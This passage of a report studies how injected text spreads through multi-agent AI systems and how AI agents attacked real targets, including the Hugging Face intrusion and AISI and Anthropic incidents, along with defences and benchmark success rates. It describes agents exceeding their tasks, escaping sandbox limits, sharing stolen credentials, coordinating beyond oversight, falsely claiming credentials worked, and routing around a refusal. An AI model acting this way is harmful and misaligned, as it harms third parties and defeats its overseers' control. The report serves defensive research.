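The researchers tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A malicious web page got them to run the attacker's code in 45 to 64 percent of attempts, averaged across models, and in every attempt for some combinations of model and orchestrator. Older forms of indirect injection almost never did so on the same systems. The newer attack probably worked better because a false error message seems to offer a way to finish the user's task, as did the fake human-verification check that got Comet to copy out a user's mail.

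In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, reported an attack on the Now Assist agents of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. By default, the agents could find one another and ask each other for help. AppOmni planted text in a record that a fairly harmless agent would read, and that agent then recruited a more powerful one to read or change other records. The agents had the access rights of the person who started the task, not those of whoever wrote the planted text. An employee with few rights could therefore leave the text in a support request and wait for an administrator's agent to open it. ServiceNow said that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation.

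### Shared memory

A single entry in shared memory reaches every agent that reads the file, including agents that start work weeks later, while a relayed message reaches only one agent at a time. The MemGhost emails showed that a stranger can easily get a false note saved. Chu cites another attack, MINJA, which used only ordinary queries and planted entries in an agent's memory in 98.2 percent of attempts. That figure doesn't measure how often an agent later acted on a planted entry.

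When agents share files, one agent can also change a file after another has checked it. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) demonstrated this in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The main agent read a file marked safe and recorded it as verified. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the file to say "compromised". OpenClaw told neither agent what the other had done, so the file was still recorded as verified after its contents had changed.

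In the accounts office, the ledger agent might check a supplier's bank details and another agent might later overwrite them. The payment agent would then find the new details beside the old verification. Cai and colleagues propose a log of every change, which an agent must consult before it relies on an earlier check. They suggest that the software should enforce this rule, since an agent may ignore a warning.

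Chu found no benchmark that tests slow attacks, which build up from one session to the next, so researchers have few ways to compare how systems handle them.

### What new subagents inherit

An orchestrator often creates subagents while it works and has to give each one some context. The easiest method is to copy all of its own context. Cai and colleagues found that OpenClaw did this for subagents that hold a continuing conversation, giving them the parent's chat history and tool settings.

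Their demonstration used a harmless rule. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever someone typed "popcorn", then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the subagent about the file, but it read the file out when they typed "popcorn" to it. An instruction planted in the main agent's context would pass to the subagent in the same way, with no further action by the attacker.

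Deleting the planted text from the parent does not remove it from existing subagents, because each works from its own copy. The firm would have to find and stop every subagent created since the text arrived.

The subagents also received more tools than they needed. By default they could use everything except the tools for managing sessions, so an agent meant to tell jokes could also change files and browse the web. The researchers had enabled command-line access, which goes beyond OpenClaw's default settings. With that access, a subagent followed instructions to set up a disguised program that would start whenever the user logged in. In another test, a subagent that reported the price of Bitcoin shut down a second subagent of the same rank when asked. A compromised agent could shut down an agent that was monitoring it in the same way.

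Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, and all the models were susceptible. They conclude that the weakness is in the framework and that changing the model would not fix it. That is plausible for the copied context, because the software passes it on regardless of which model is used. But they give no success rates, so some models may still refuse such instructions far more often than others.

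Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, limited the spread by starting each subagent with a short description of its task. Planted text then reaches a subagent only if the parent includes it in that description. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the frameworks having fewer features, and warn that the protection could disappear as developers add more.

### Do models obey other agents more readily than documents?

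The best-known figures on trust between agents come from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025). Its first version reported that 41.2 percent of models yielded to direct injection, 52.9 percent to a poisoned document and 82.4 percent to a request from another agent. These are shares of the 17 models tested, not of attempts, so 82.4 percent means that 14 models installed the attacker's program.

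In the direct test, the user gave an agent the text of an infected document and asked it to run the command inside if the command seemed safe. In the document test, the agent retrieved a file with the same command hidden in it while answering an ordinary question. In the third test, one agent read the infected file and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the computer's command line.

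The 82.4 percent includes models that also obeyed the direct request, so a better measure of trust between agents is how many models changed their answer. In the study's detailed results, ten models refused the direct request, and eight of those ten obeyed the fellow agent. The study lists one small model, Llama 3 8B, as vulnerable to direct injection in one place and resistant in another. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, ran the command when it came from a document but refused it when it came from a fellow agent.

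Lupinacci and colleagues say that their design isolates trust between agents as the only factor, but the instructions also differed. The direct request invited the model to look for something malicious, while the second agent in the third test had been told that other agents would call on it to complete operations. This difference in wording may have changed some of the eight models' answers.

A revised version of the study tested 18 models with six versions of the attack text and counted a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in even one of up to 18 trials.

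| Source of the request | First version, 17 models | Revised version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| A retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| A fellow agent | 82.4% | 100% |

Once the attacker could try several wordings, nearly every route worked on nearly every model, and the gap in success between attacks from the user and attacks from a fellow agent shrank from 41 percentage points to less than six. Attacks from a fellow agent were still more reliable than attacks from a document. The most effective wording from an agent worked on all 18 models, while the most effective wording in a document worked on about 78 percent.

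The revised study also gave three of the models a narrower tool, meant only to test the connection to another computer. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the models passed the tool an address with the malicious command attached. The attack through a fellow agent failed, because the second agent used only the address and dropped the command. With a file-search tool that could also run commands, that attack worked on all three models. Its success therefore depended on the second agent's tools as well as its trust in the first.

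Paul and Nandy found a different order. They built a system of six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, and counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its role. Attacks succeeded in 43 percent of attempts made through documents and other tool outputs, 31 percent of those made through messages between agents, 28 percent of those that manipulated the orchestrator's decisions, and 19 percent of those made through direct requests from the user.

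These rates come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024. For each kind of attack, Paul and Nandy report the rate for the model that did worst, so a system built on any one of the three might do better. Their percentages are of attempts, while those of Lupinacci and colleagues are of models, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Both teams found that attacks through other agents worked more often than direct requests, but they disagree about whether another agent or a document is the more dangerous source.

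### A simple spreading model

The number of connections between agents affects how far a compromise spreads. If each compromised agent sends the attacker's text to *k* others, and each of those has a probability *q* of being redirected, then each compromised agent compromises *kq* more on average.

With *k* = 4 and *q* = 0.2, the average is 0.8. Each round is smaller than the one before, and the spread eventually stops. The expected total, including the first agent, is:

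*1 / (1 − kq) = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5*

With *k* = 4 and *q* = 0.5, the average is 2, so the number of new compromises doubles each round.

| Round | Expected new compromises, *q* = 0.2 | Expected new compromises, *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 32 |

Individual attacks vary widely around these averages. At *q* = 0.2, the first agent has a 41 percent chance (0.8 to the fourth power) of redirecting nobody. At *q* = 0.5, the spread still dies out in about 9 percent of cases.

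A firm can reduce either number. If *q* stays at 0.5 but each agent may write to only one other, the average falls from 2 to 0.5 and the expected total is two compromised agents. Restricting which agents each one may write to is usually easier than making a model twice as hard to fool.

The model assumes that every compromised agent makes one attempt on *k* agents that nobody has reached before, that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, and that nobody intervenes. Real systems break each of these assumptions:

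- A small system soon runs out of new agents. Six agents cannot sustain even three rounds of doubling.
- Agents often run on the same model, so text that fools one will probably fool the others. The real outcome may then be closer to all or nothing than the average suggests.
- Shared memory raises *k* to the number of agents that read the file.
- In a chain, every agent on the way has to pass the text on. If each does so with a probability of 0.5, an attack that needs three handovers succeeds 12.5 percent of the time.
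- Agents that stay compromised can keep trying, so even a low *q* may be enough in the end.

Lee and Tiwari simulated a small town of 10 to 50 agents running GPT-4o, one of which was compromised at the start. Each turn, they paired the agents at random for conversation. The attack reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns when there were ten agents and 6.3 turns when there were twenty. Because each agent had one partner per turn, the number of compromised agents could at most double each turn, so reaching all ten agents required at least four turns and reaching all twenty required at least five. The attack spread almost as fast as the pairings allowed, which suggests that a compromised agent usually compromised its partner.

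The result depended on the agents continuing to recall the planted text. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them, and the planted text got the model to rate it highly. When the text didn't influence its own rating, the agents soon stopped recalling it and the number of compromised agents fell to zero. The simulation had no real tools or tasks, so it shows how text can spread in conversation but not how fast it would spread through a company's software.

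The number of compromised agents does not measure the harm. In an accounts office, an attack that misleads the mail agent and the payment agent does more damage than one that spreads through fifty agents with only read access.

### Forged approvals and authorisation outside the model

An attacker can plant a claim that someone has already approved an action, rather than a request to perform it. Paul and Nandy give the example of a compliance agent that reads an instruction in a tool's response to approve every request. The agent sends an approval to the orchestrator, which passes it on without a second check. The firm had added the compliance agent as a safeguard, but after the attack its approvals give false assurance.

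In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested whether a firm could stop the harmful action even after such an agent had failed. Their system had a Supervisor that assigned the work in a fixed order, a Researcher that retrieved documents, a Validator that approved or rejected the task, and an Executor that changed records in a database of old emails. They used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the main tests three times.

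The Executor could act only after two checks outside the model succeeded. The first required a signed token that was valid once and only for that task. The second compared the proposed action with a written policy, without using the Validator's output.

The researchers simulated a compromised reviewer by replacing the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. The Executor carried out every unsafe task without the two checks and none with both, although the Validator still approved all of them. The researchers then gave the attacker the signing key and tested each check separately.

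| Checks before the Executor acts | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token failed because an attacker who holds the key can sign anything. A signature proves who sent a message, but not whether the sender should be allowed to take the requested action.

This casts some doubt on a result from Paul and Nandy, who report that signing messages between agents cut the success rate of attacks through those messages from 31 percent to 2.8 percent. They explain that planted text cannot forge a signature, which would stop an outsider from inserting a message between two agents. But a mail agent that has been misled by an email signs its own summary with a valid signature. Their signed messages also list every agent that contributed, which may have helped the next agent spot a problem, but they do not report testing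 that list separately. They report an overall attack success rate of 4.2 percent with three further defences added, although their figures for the separate kinds of attack average about 3.2 percent.

The policy test's count of zero unsafe tasks also needs careful interpretation. The first policy used the same labels that the researchers used for scoring, so it could hardly get a task wrong. They repeated the test with a short, handwritten list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again the Executor carried out no unsafe task. But the same team wrote the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The study therefore shows that a correct policy still prevents unsafe tasks when the reviewing model fails, but not how hard it would be to write such a policy for a real company. In the accounts office, the policy would have to specify each supplier's account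 number as well as list the approved suppliers.

Cai and colleagues propose a similar check for newly created subagents. A central registry would record each subagent's permitted tools when its parent creates it, and the software would consult it before every action. Nobody could widen the permissions afterwards, and a parent could not grant access it lacked. In the Bitcoin example, the registry would block the shutdown because only a subagent's parent may stop it. Cai and colleagues explain how this would have prevented their attacks but report no measurements. CaMeL, a defence designed for single agents, also enforces its controls in ordinary software.

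### When a reviewing agent helps

Adding agents could also help, because a second agent might notice an error that the first one missed. If reviewing agents catch enough attacks, a larger group could be safer than a single agent.

Safin and colleagues found some support for this in a second attack, in which they left the Validator intact and put a false approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator rejected all 24 unsafe tasks in each of the three runs, even without the outside checks. But the false approval also led it to reject about half of the legitimate tasks (59 percent in one set of runs and 49 percent in another), which would probably make it impractical for a firm to use.

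The researchers then added another agent, the Observer, which looked only for claims of prior approval and deleted them before the Validator read the text. Wrongly rejected tasks fell from 49 to 7 percent. However, the Validator also began approving unsafe tasks, three out of 72 (4.2 percent), though the policy check stopped all three. The planted text claimed approval openly, which made the claims easy to find, and Safin and colleagues warn that a subtler attack could get past the Observer.

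When a reviewing agent refuses an action, the system also has to prevent other agents from carrying it out. In one of the tests by Triedman and colleagues, an AutoGen coding agent refused to write malicious code. The agent that read files then wrote it, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. An orchestrator that treats a refusal as an obstacle can look for another agent to do the work. The Dark Side study found a similar problem within single models, several of which identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

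A reviewer's effectiveness also depends on what it can see. Paul and Nandy used a monitoring agent that could read all messages but send none. It compared the messages with the expected pattern of who writes to whom. On its own, it reduced the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator from 28 to 4.5 percent. The success rate of attacks through documents fell only from 43 to 38 percent, because a document can mislead the agent that reads it without changing the pattern of messages.

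A reviewing agent that reads only the mail agent's summary would see a genuine supplier, a plausible amount and a note that the account change is confirmed. It could judge the change better if it had the original email and last month's account number. The firm should also stop the payment agent from proceeding if the reviewer objects.

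## Groups of agents as attackers

The agents in the accounts office did harm only because a stranger had misled them. Agents can also carry out an intrusion themselves, with many working on one target at once. Sometimes a person directs them, but agents have also broken into outside systems while working on a task that did not call for it.

### What changes for the organisation under attack

A human team can follow only a few routes into a network at a time, while a group of agents can try hundreds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

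*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.01 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with 100 independent attempts and 99.9 percent with 700. Agents running on the same model tend to fail in the same places, so the real chance may be lower. Sharing findings raises the chance, because once one agent finds a weakness, the others can build on it.

Agents can also share leaked credentials. If one agent posts a password where the others can read it, blocking that agent achieves little because the others can still use the password. Short-lived credentials help, but hundreds of agents can do a lot with an hour of access.

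### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that it says worked for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and over the next ten days banned the accounts it found.

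The operators built software in which Claude split each attack into small jobs for subagents, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps: moving from scanning to breaking in, using stolen credentials to reach more systems, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

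The agents used stolen credentials to move from one system to the next. Claude collected the credentials from internal services and configuration files, tried them across the network and recorded which systems each one opened. In one database, it logged in with a stolen credential, extracted password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and identified the most powerful accounts. It also created a new account for later use, which would have stayed open even if the stolen credential had been rotated.

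Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, without giving an exact number. Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have little evidence to check this account against. Reports on hacking groups often list technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other firms can search their own logs. Anthropic's report includes none, and it doesn't name the victims or explain how Anthropic linked the group to China. The 80 to 90 percent estimate is based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, and Anthropic cannot see what the operators did with other tools. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the report's advice that security teams should use AI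 for defence. But the report also mentions the invented credentials, which a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking exercise called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but some got around both limits. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets.

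OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

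Nobody had organised these agents into a team. One agent started the board to ask for help with a task that turned out to be impossible. Another became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents used terms such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the others.

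When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them soon joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they gave more weight to helping their "peers". One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

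In its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the exercise's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found a different main motive. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but expected the scoring system to reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on a check of this kind, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

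OpenAI, in its technical report of August 2026, traces how credentials passed through the group:

1. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the site and posted the credentials on the board.
2. On 11 July an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files. Agents in other runs repeated this and posted a credential for Hugging Face's own production systems, the ones that run the live site.
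3. An agent in another run used that credential to obtain keys to cloud storage, then told the board that they worked.
4. Another agent took a production credential from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset.

An agent could thus use access it had not obtained itself. In under 13 hours, the group went from running code on one part of a server system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By the end, agents had run code on 41 production workers (the programs that process datasets for the site), downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

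One agent opened a draft change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, though the company published it on 16 July while still assessing the damage.

The defenders also had a lot of activity to review, as Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions over four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI realised this on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already rotated two of those credentials.

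OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when an alert led its staff to agents using the same kind of message board, but the staff on duty advised that the exercise did not need to stop. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to go through about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. Their descriptions of individual agents are therefore less certain than the intrusion itself, which Hugging Face reconstructed from its own evidence.

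### Real targets in other tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

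In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. One agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs don't give a reliable failure rate, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

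Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

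In four runs against one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

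These runs did not involve a coordinated group. They show that one agent can do such damage with basic techniques, including guessing weak passwords.

### Who set the goal

The difference between an outsider who directs agents and agents that exceed their task affects which defences can help.

| Case | Assigned task | Who chose the real targets |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Break into organisations, under the pretence of security testing | The human operators |
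| Hugging Face | Break into a test program through one specified flaw | The agents |
| AISI's runs | Solve an exercise on a simulated network | The agents |
| Anthropic's runs | Find a flag in a fictional company's network | The agents, usually because they took real systems for part of the exercise |

Anthropic's runs are the least clear case. The models had orders to attack something and false information about where they were, so Anthropic attributes the breaches more to a faulty test setup than to the models' aims. That explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and continued anyway. In two of those runs, it continued after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

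An injection filter checks incoming text for unauthorized instructions. When an agent exceeds its task unprompted, there may be none to find. The agent that started the message board in OpenAI's test was working on the task OpenAI had given it, and attacking another company would have been wrong even if everything the agent had read was genuine. A filter might have caught some later messages, because agents sent one another requests, much as injected instructions spread through a group. But many messages only shared ideas and findings, and they came from OpenAI's own agents.

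Filters can still protect the targets. One of AISI's agents planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools, and a filter on those tools might have blocked the instructions, but it would not have alerted AISI to its own agent's behavior. AISI found out from unusual network traffic, and OpenAI's July alert came from unusual activity by internal accounts. This kind of monitoring, and limits on which systems an agent can reach, apply whether an outsider's text or the agent's own reasoning led to the action.

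### What tests without safeguards say about ordinary use

All three organisations had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI argues that its products would have behaved differently. When it repeated the exercise in preliminary experiments with the standard instructions and software of Codex, its coding agent, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies were assessing their own products, though Wijk and colleagues also think OpenAI's filters would probably have stopped many of the actions.

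The tasks were also unusual. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The figure of 700 attackers therefore cannot show how often an office assistant or a browser agent would do something similar, and AISI gives the same warning about its own runs.

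But agents also face impossible tasks in ordinary work, when files go missing or logins fail. No attacker had misled the coding assistant in the NordLayer case, yet it collected all the computer's environment variables when its configuration file was missing. That was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but in both cases an agent responded to an obstacle by taking more access than its task required. A filter designed to recognise hacking would probably not flag an assistant that reads a settings file or uses a colleague's key.

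Switching off the filters also did not remove the models' safety training, yet of the three Anthropic models, only the newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, but without the number of runs, we can't tell how often such incidents happen.

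The objection is weakest for attacks that people direct. The GTG-1002 operators used Anthropic's service and got Claude to cooperate by lying about who they were. OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of agents deliberately, and attackers who run their own models can leave out the safeguards.

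## How often injections are attempted and how often they succeed

The demonstrations against Comet, Atlas and other browsers proved that planted text can redirect an agent, but each needed only one success. To learn how often an attack works, researchers repeat it and calculate its attack success rate, which is 3 percent if 30 of 1,000 attempts succeed.

### What raises or lowers the rate

Attacks on the same model can succeed less than 1 percent of the time in one test and more than 90 percent in another, partly because some attackers' goals are harder to achieve than others. In *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40.57 percent of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded when they only had to change the model's answer, compared with 7.90 percent when they had to change something in the software the model was using.

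Testers also differ over what counts as success. AgentDojo (2024) and WASP (2025), two earlier benchmarks, plant instructions in material that agents read during simulated tasks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) points out that a WASP rate of 58.3 percent counts intermediate steps towards the attacker's goal. The rate therefore includes runs in which the attacker never reached that goal. SOPBench is stricter and counts only private data that the agent copies exactly.

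Chen and colleagues measured very different injection success rates for Sonnet 5 in two tests that defined success differently. In one, a second model judged that Sonnet 5 had followed the injection on at least 19.74 percent of pages. In the other, the injection had to achieve a fixed goal, and the original injections did so in 2.05 percent of tasks. The tests also differed in other ways, so the definition of success may not explain the whole gap.

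A tester can attack either the model alone or the finished product, which may filter incoming text or ask the user before taking a risky step. The success rate against the model alone may therefore overstate the risk to the product's users.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The calculation is the same as for a group of agents trying many ways into a network. For *k* independent attempts at success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

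*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

At a rate of 1 percent, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63 percent chance.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and three sets of results show how far success rates can differ from those the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. The technology site VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without safeguards. Chen and colleagues started each attack with an injection from a real web page, then had language models study each failure and rewrite the text, for up to 64 attempts in all.

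| Model | Success on first attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (Gray Swan) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 (Gray Swan) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (graphical interface) | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 5 (Chen and colleagues) | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 (Chen and colleagues) | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.23% |
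| Kimi K2 (Chen and colleagues) | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.41% |

Results can fall below the prediction because attempts on some targets always fail. Suppose an injection succeeds 10 percent of the time on one page in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 1 percent, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen page have only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating identical text may add even less, because a model that refused it once will often refuse it again for the same reason.

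An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* rises over repeated attempts. That probably explains the results for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2. Sonnet 5 stayed well below the prediction even against revised attacks, which suggests that many of its tasks were hard to attack however the injection was worded. The rates for trust between agents also rose sharply when one success in up to 18 trials was enough to count.

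An attacker can get many attempts from one injection planted on a public web page. If 10,000 agents each read the page once and the injection succeeds 1 percent of the time, about 100 will follow its instructions.

### BrowseSafe++ and injections from real websites

In most earlier tests, researchers wrote the injections themselves. BrowseSafe++, from October 2026, takes most of its injections from websites that a working browser agent had visited. It comes from two universities and Perplexity, which makes Comet. One co-author is Kyle Polley, the security lead who commented on the Trail of Bits audit.

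The researchers began with pages that the agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and its filters had picked out. After removing duplicates, they had about 1.09 million. Three language models judged each page twice, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages judged to contain an injection at least four times out of six. Further checks left 32,187, to which they added 6,488 from BrowseSafe, a smaller benchmark. They left the injections unchanged but replaced private details in the surrounding text.

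Each attacked page has a matching copy without the injection, so a detector cannot score well just by recognising the type of page, as it could if most attacked pages were forums and most harmless ones were news articles.

Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to identify which pages contained an injection. Half of the test pages contained one, so the share of attacks each model missed can be calculated from its published scores. The table covers pages in HTML, the code that defines a web page.

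| Detector | Injections missed | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About 3% | 14.32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 20% | 4.03% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | About 2% | 1.35% |

The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, to spot prompt injections. It had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. False alarms may matter most to an ordinary user, because nearly all the pages people visit are harmless. GPT-6 Astra would flag about 143 out of 1,000 harmless pages.

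Detecting an attack did not reliably stop a model from following it. In 74.15 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in a separate detection test. A model may detect attacks only when it is prompted to look for them.

The researchers ran seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked in 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks. The revised injections worked in 30.66 percent of tasks for Sonnet 5, 65.23 percent for GPT-5.5, and between 78.81 and 95.41 percent for the other five models. On 284 tasks, they worked against all seven models. Goals that required changing data were harder to achieve, but the injections still achieved them in 28.52 percent of tasks with GPT-5.5 and in at least 59.45 percent with the five weaker models.

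The low initial figures reflect the web that year, when most people who planted text were not trying very hard. The high ones are for an attacker who can watch the agent fail and revise the text. Someone targeting a commercial browser could do much of this by installing a copy and testing pages on it. But the researchers attacked models in a test environment, without the full protections of a commercial browser. They also did not try revised attacks on GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

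### A browser benchmark in which the attacks failed

In June 2026, Saban, of the AI evaluation company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, published a browser benchmark with a far more reassuring result. The benchmark has 793 test runs on eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. Saban wrote 56 attack templates by hand, some based on techniques from earlier papers that reported success rates between 42 and 98 percent.

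Most of the runs (564) gave older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, a single step to perform, and about 6.5 percent of those attacks worked. The successful attacks typically told the agent that its task was already complete. On longer tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of 140 attacks succeeded. Saban excluded a bank task on which two attacks had seemed to work, because the correct balance had changed during the experiment.

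Although none of the 140 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be above zero. Saban gives 2.60 percent as the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. At that rate, there would still be a 2.5 percent chance of seeing no successes in 140 attempts. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

Saban also varied the agent's standing instructions. The attacks failed even when Sonnet 4.6 was told to follow any notices on the page, so its resistance seems to come from training. An automated attacker that added random strings to the templates never succeeded in 100 runs. But it had only five tries at each case and cost about $10, and Saban warns that a better-funded attacker might succeed. Chen and colleagues' attackers had up to 64 tries and a language model to explain each failure, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies' results.

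The same two models did badly outside the browser. Saban planted instructions in skill files, documents that coding agents load for guidance. The best attack worked in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The average success rates across attack methods were 33.3 and 66.8 percent, respectively. Saban concludes that developers have trained their models mainly against attacks in the browser. Skill files are also supposed to contain instructions, so an agent has more reason to obey text in a skill file than a comment on a web page.

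Saban also found that four of six earlier attack studies had tested models that are no longer available and had not released their most effective attack texts. Nobody can now repeat those tests exactly, so their high success rates are a poor guide to current products.

### What developers publish

Anthropic has published results for its browser extension with and without safeguards. An automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic measured the share of attacks that worked. For Opus 4.5, the rate was 8.0 percent without safeguards. The first safeguards reduced it only to 7.6 percent, and improved ones reduced it to 1.4 percent. The table adds results from other tests that VentureBeat reported.

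| Model | Setting and measure | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Browser, share of attacks | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Browser, share of attacks | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, share of attacks | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, any success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, single attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% |

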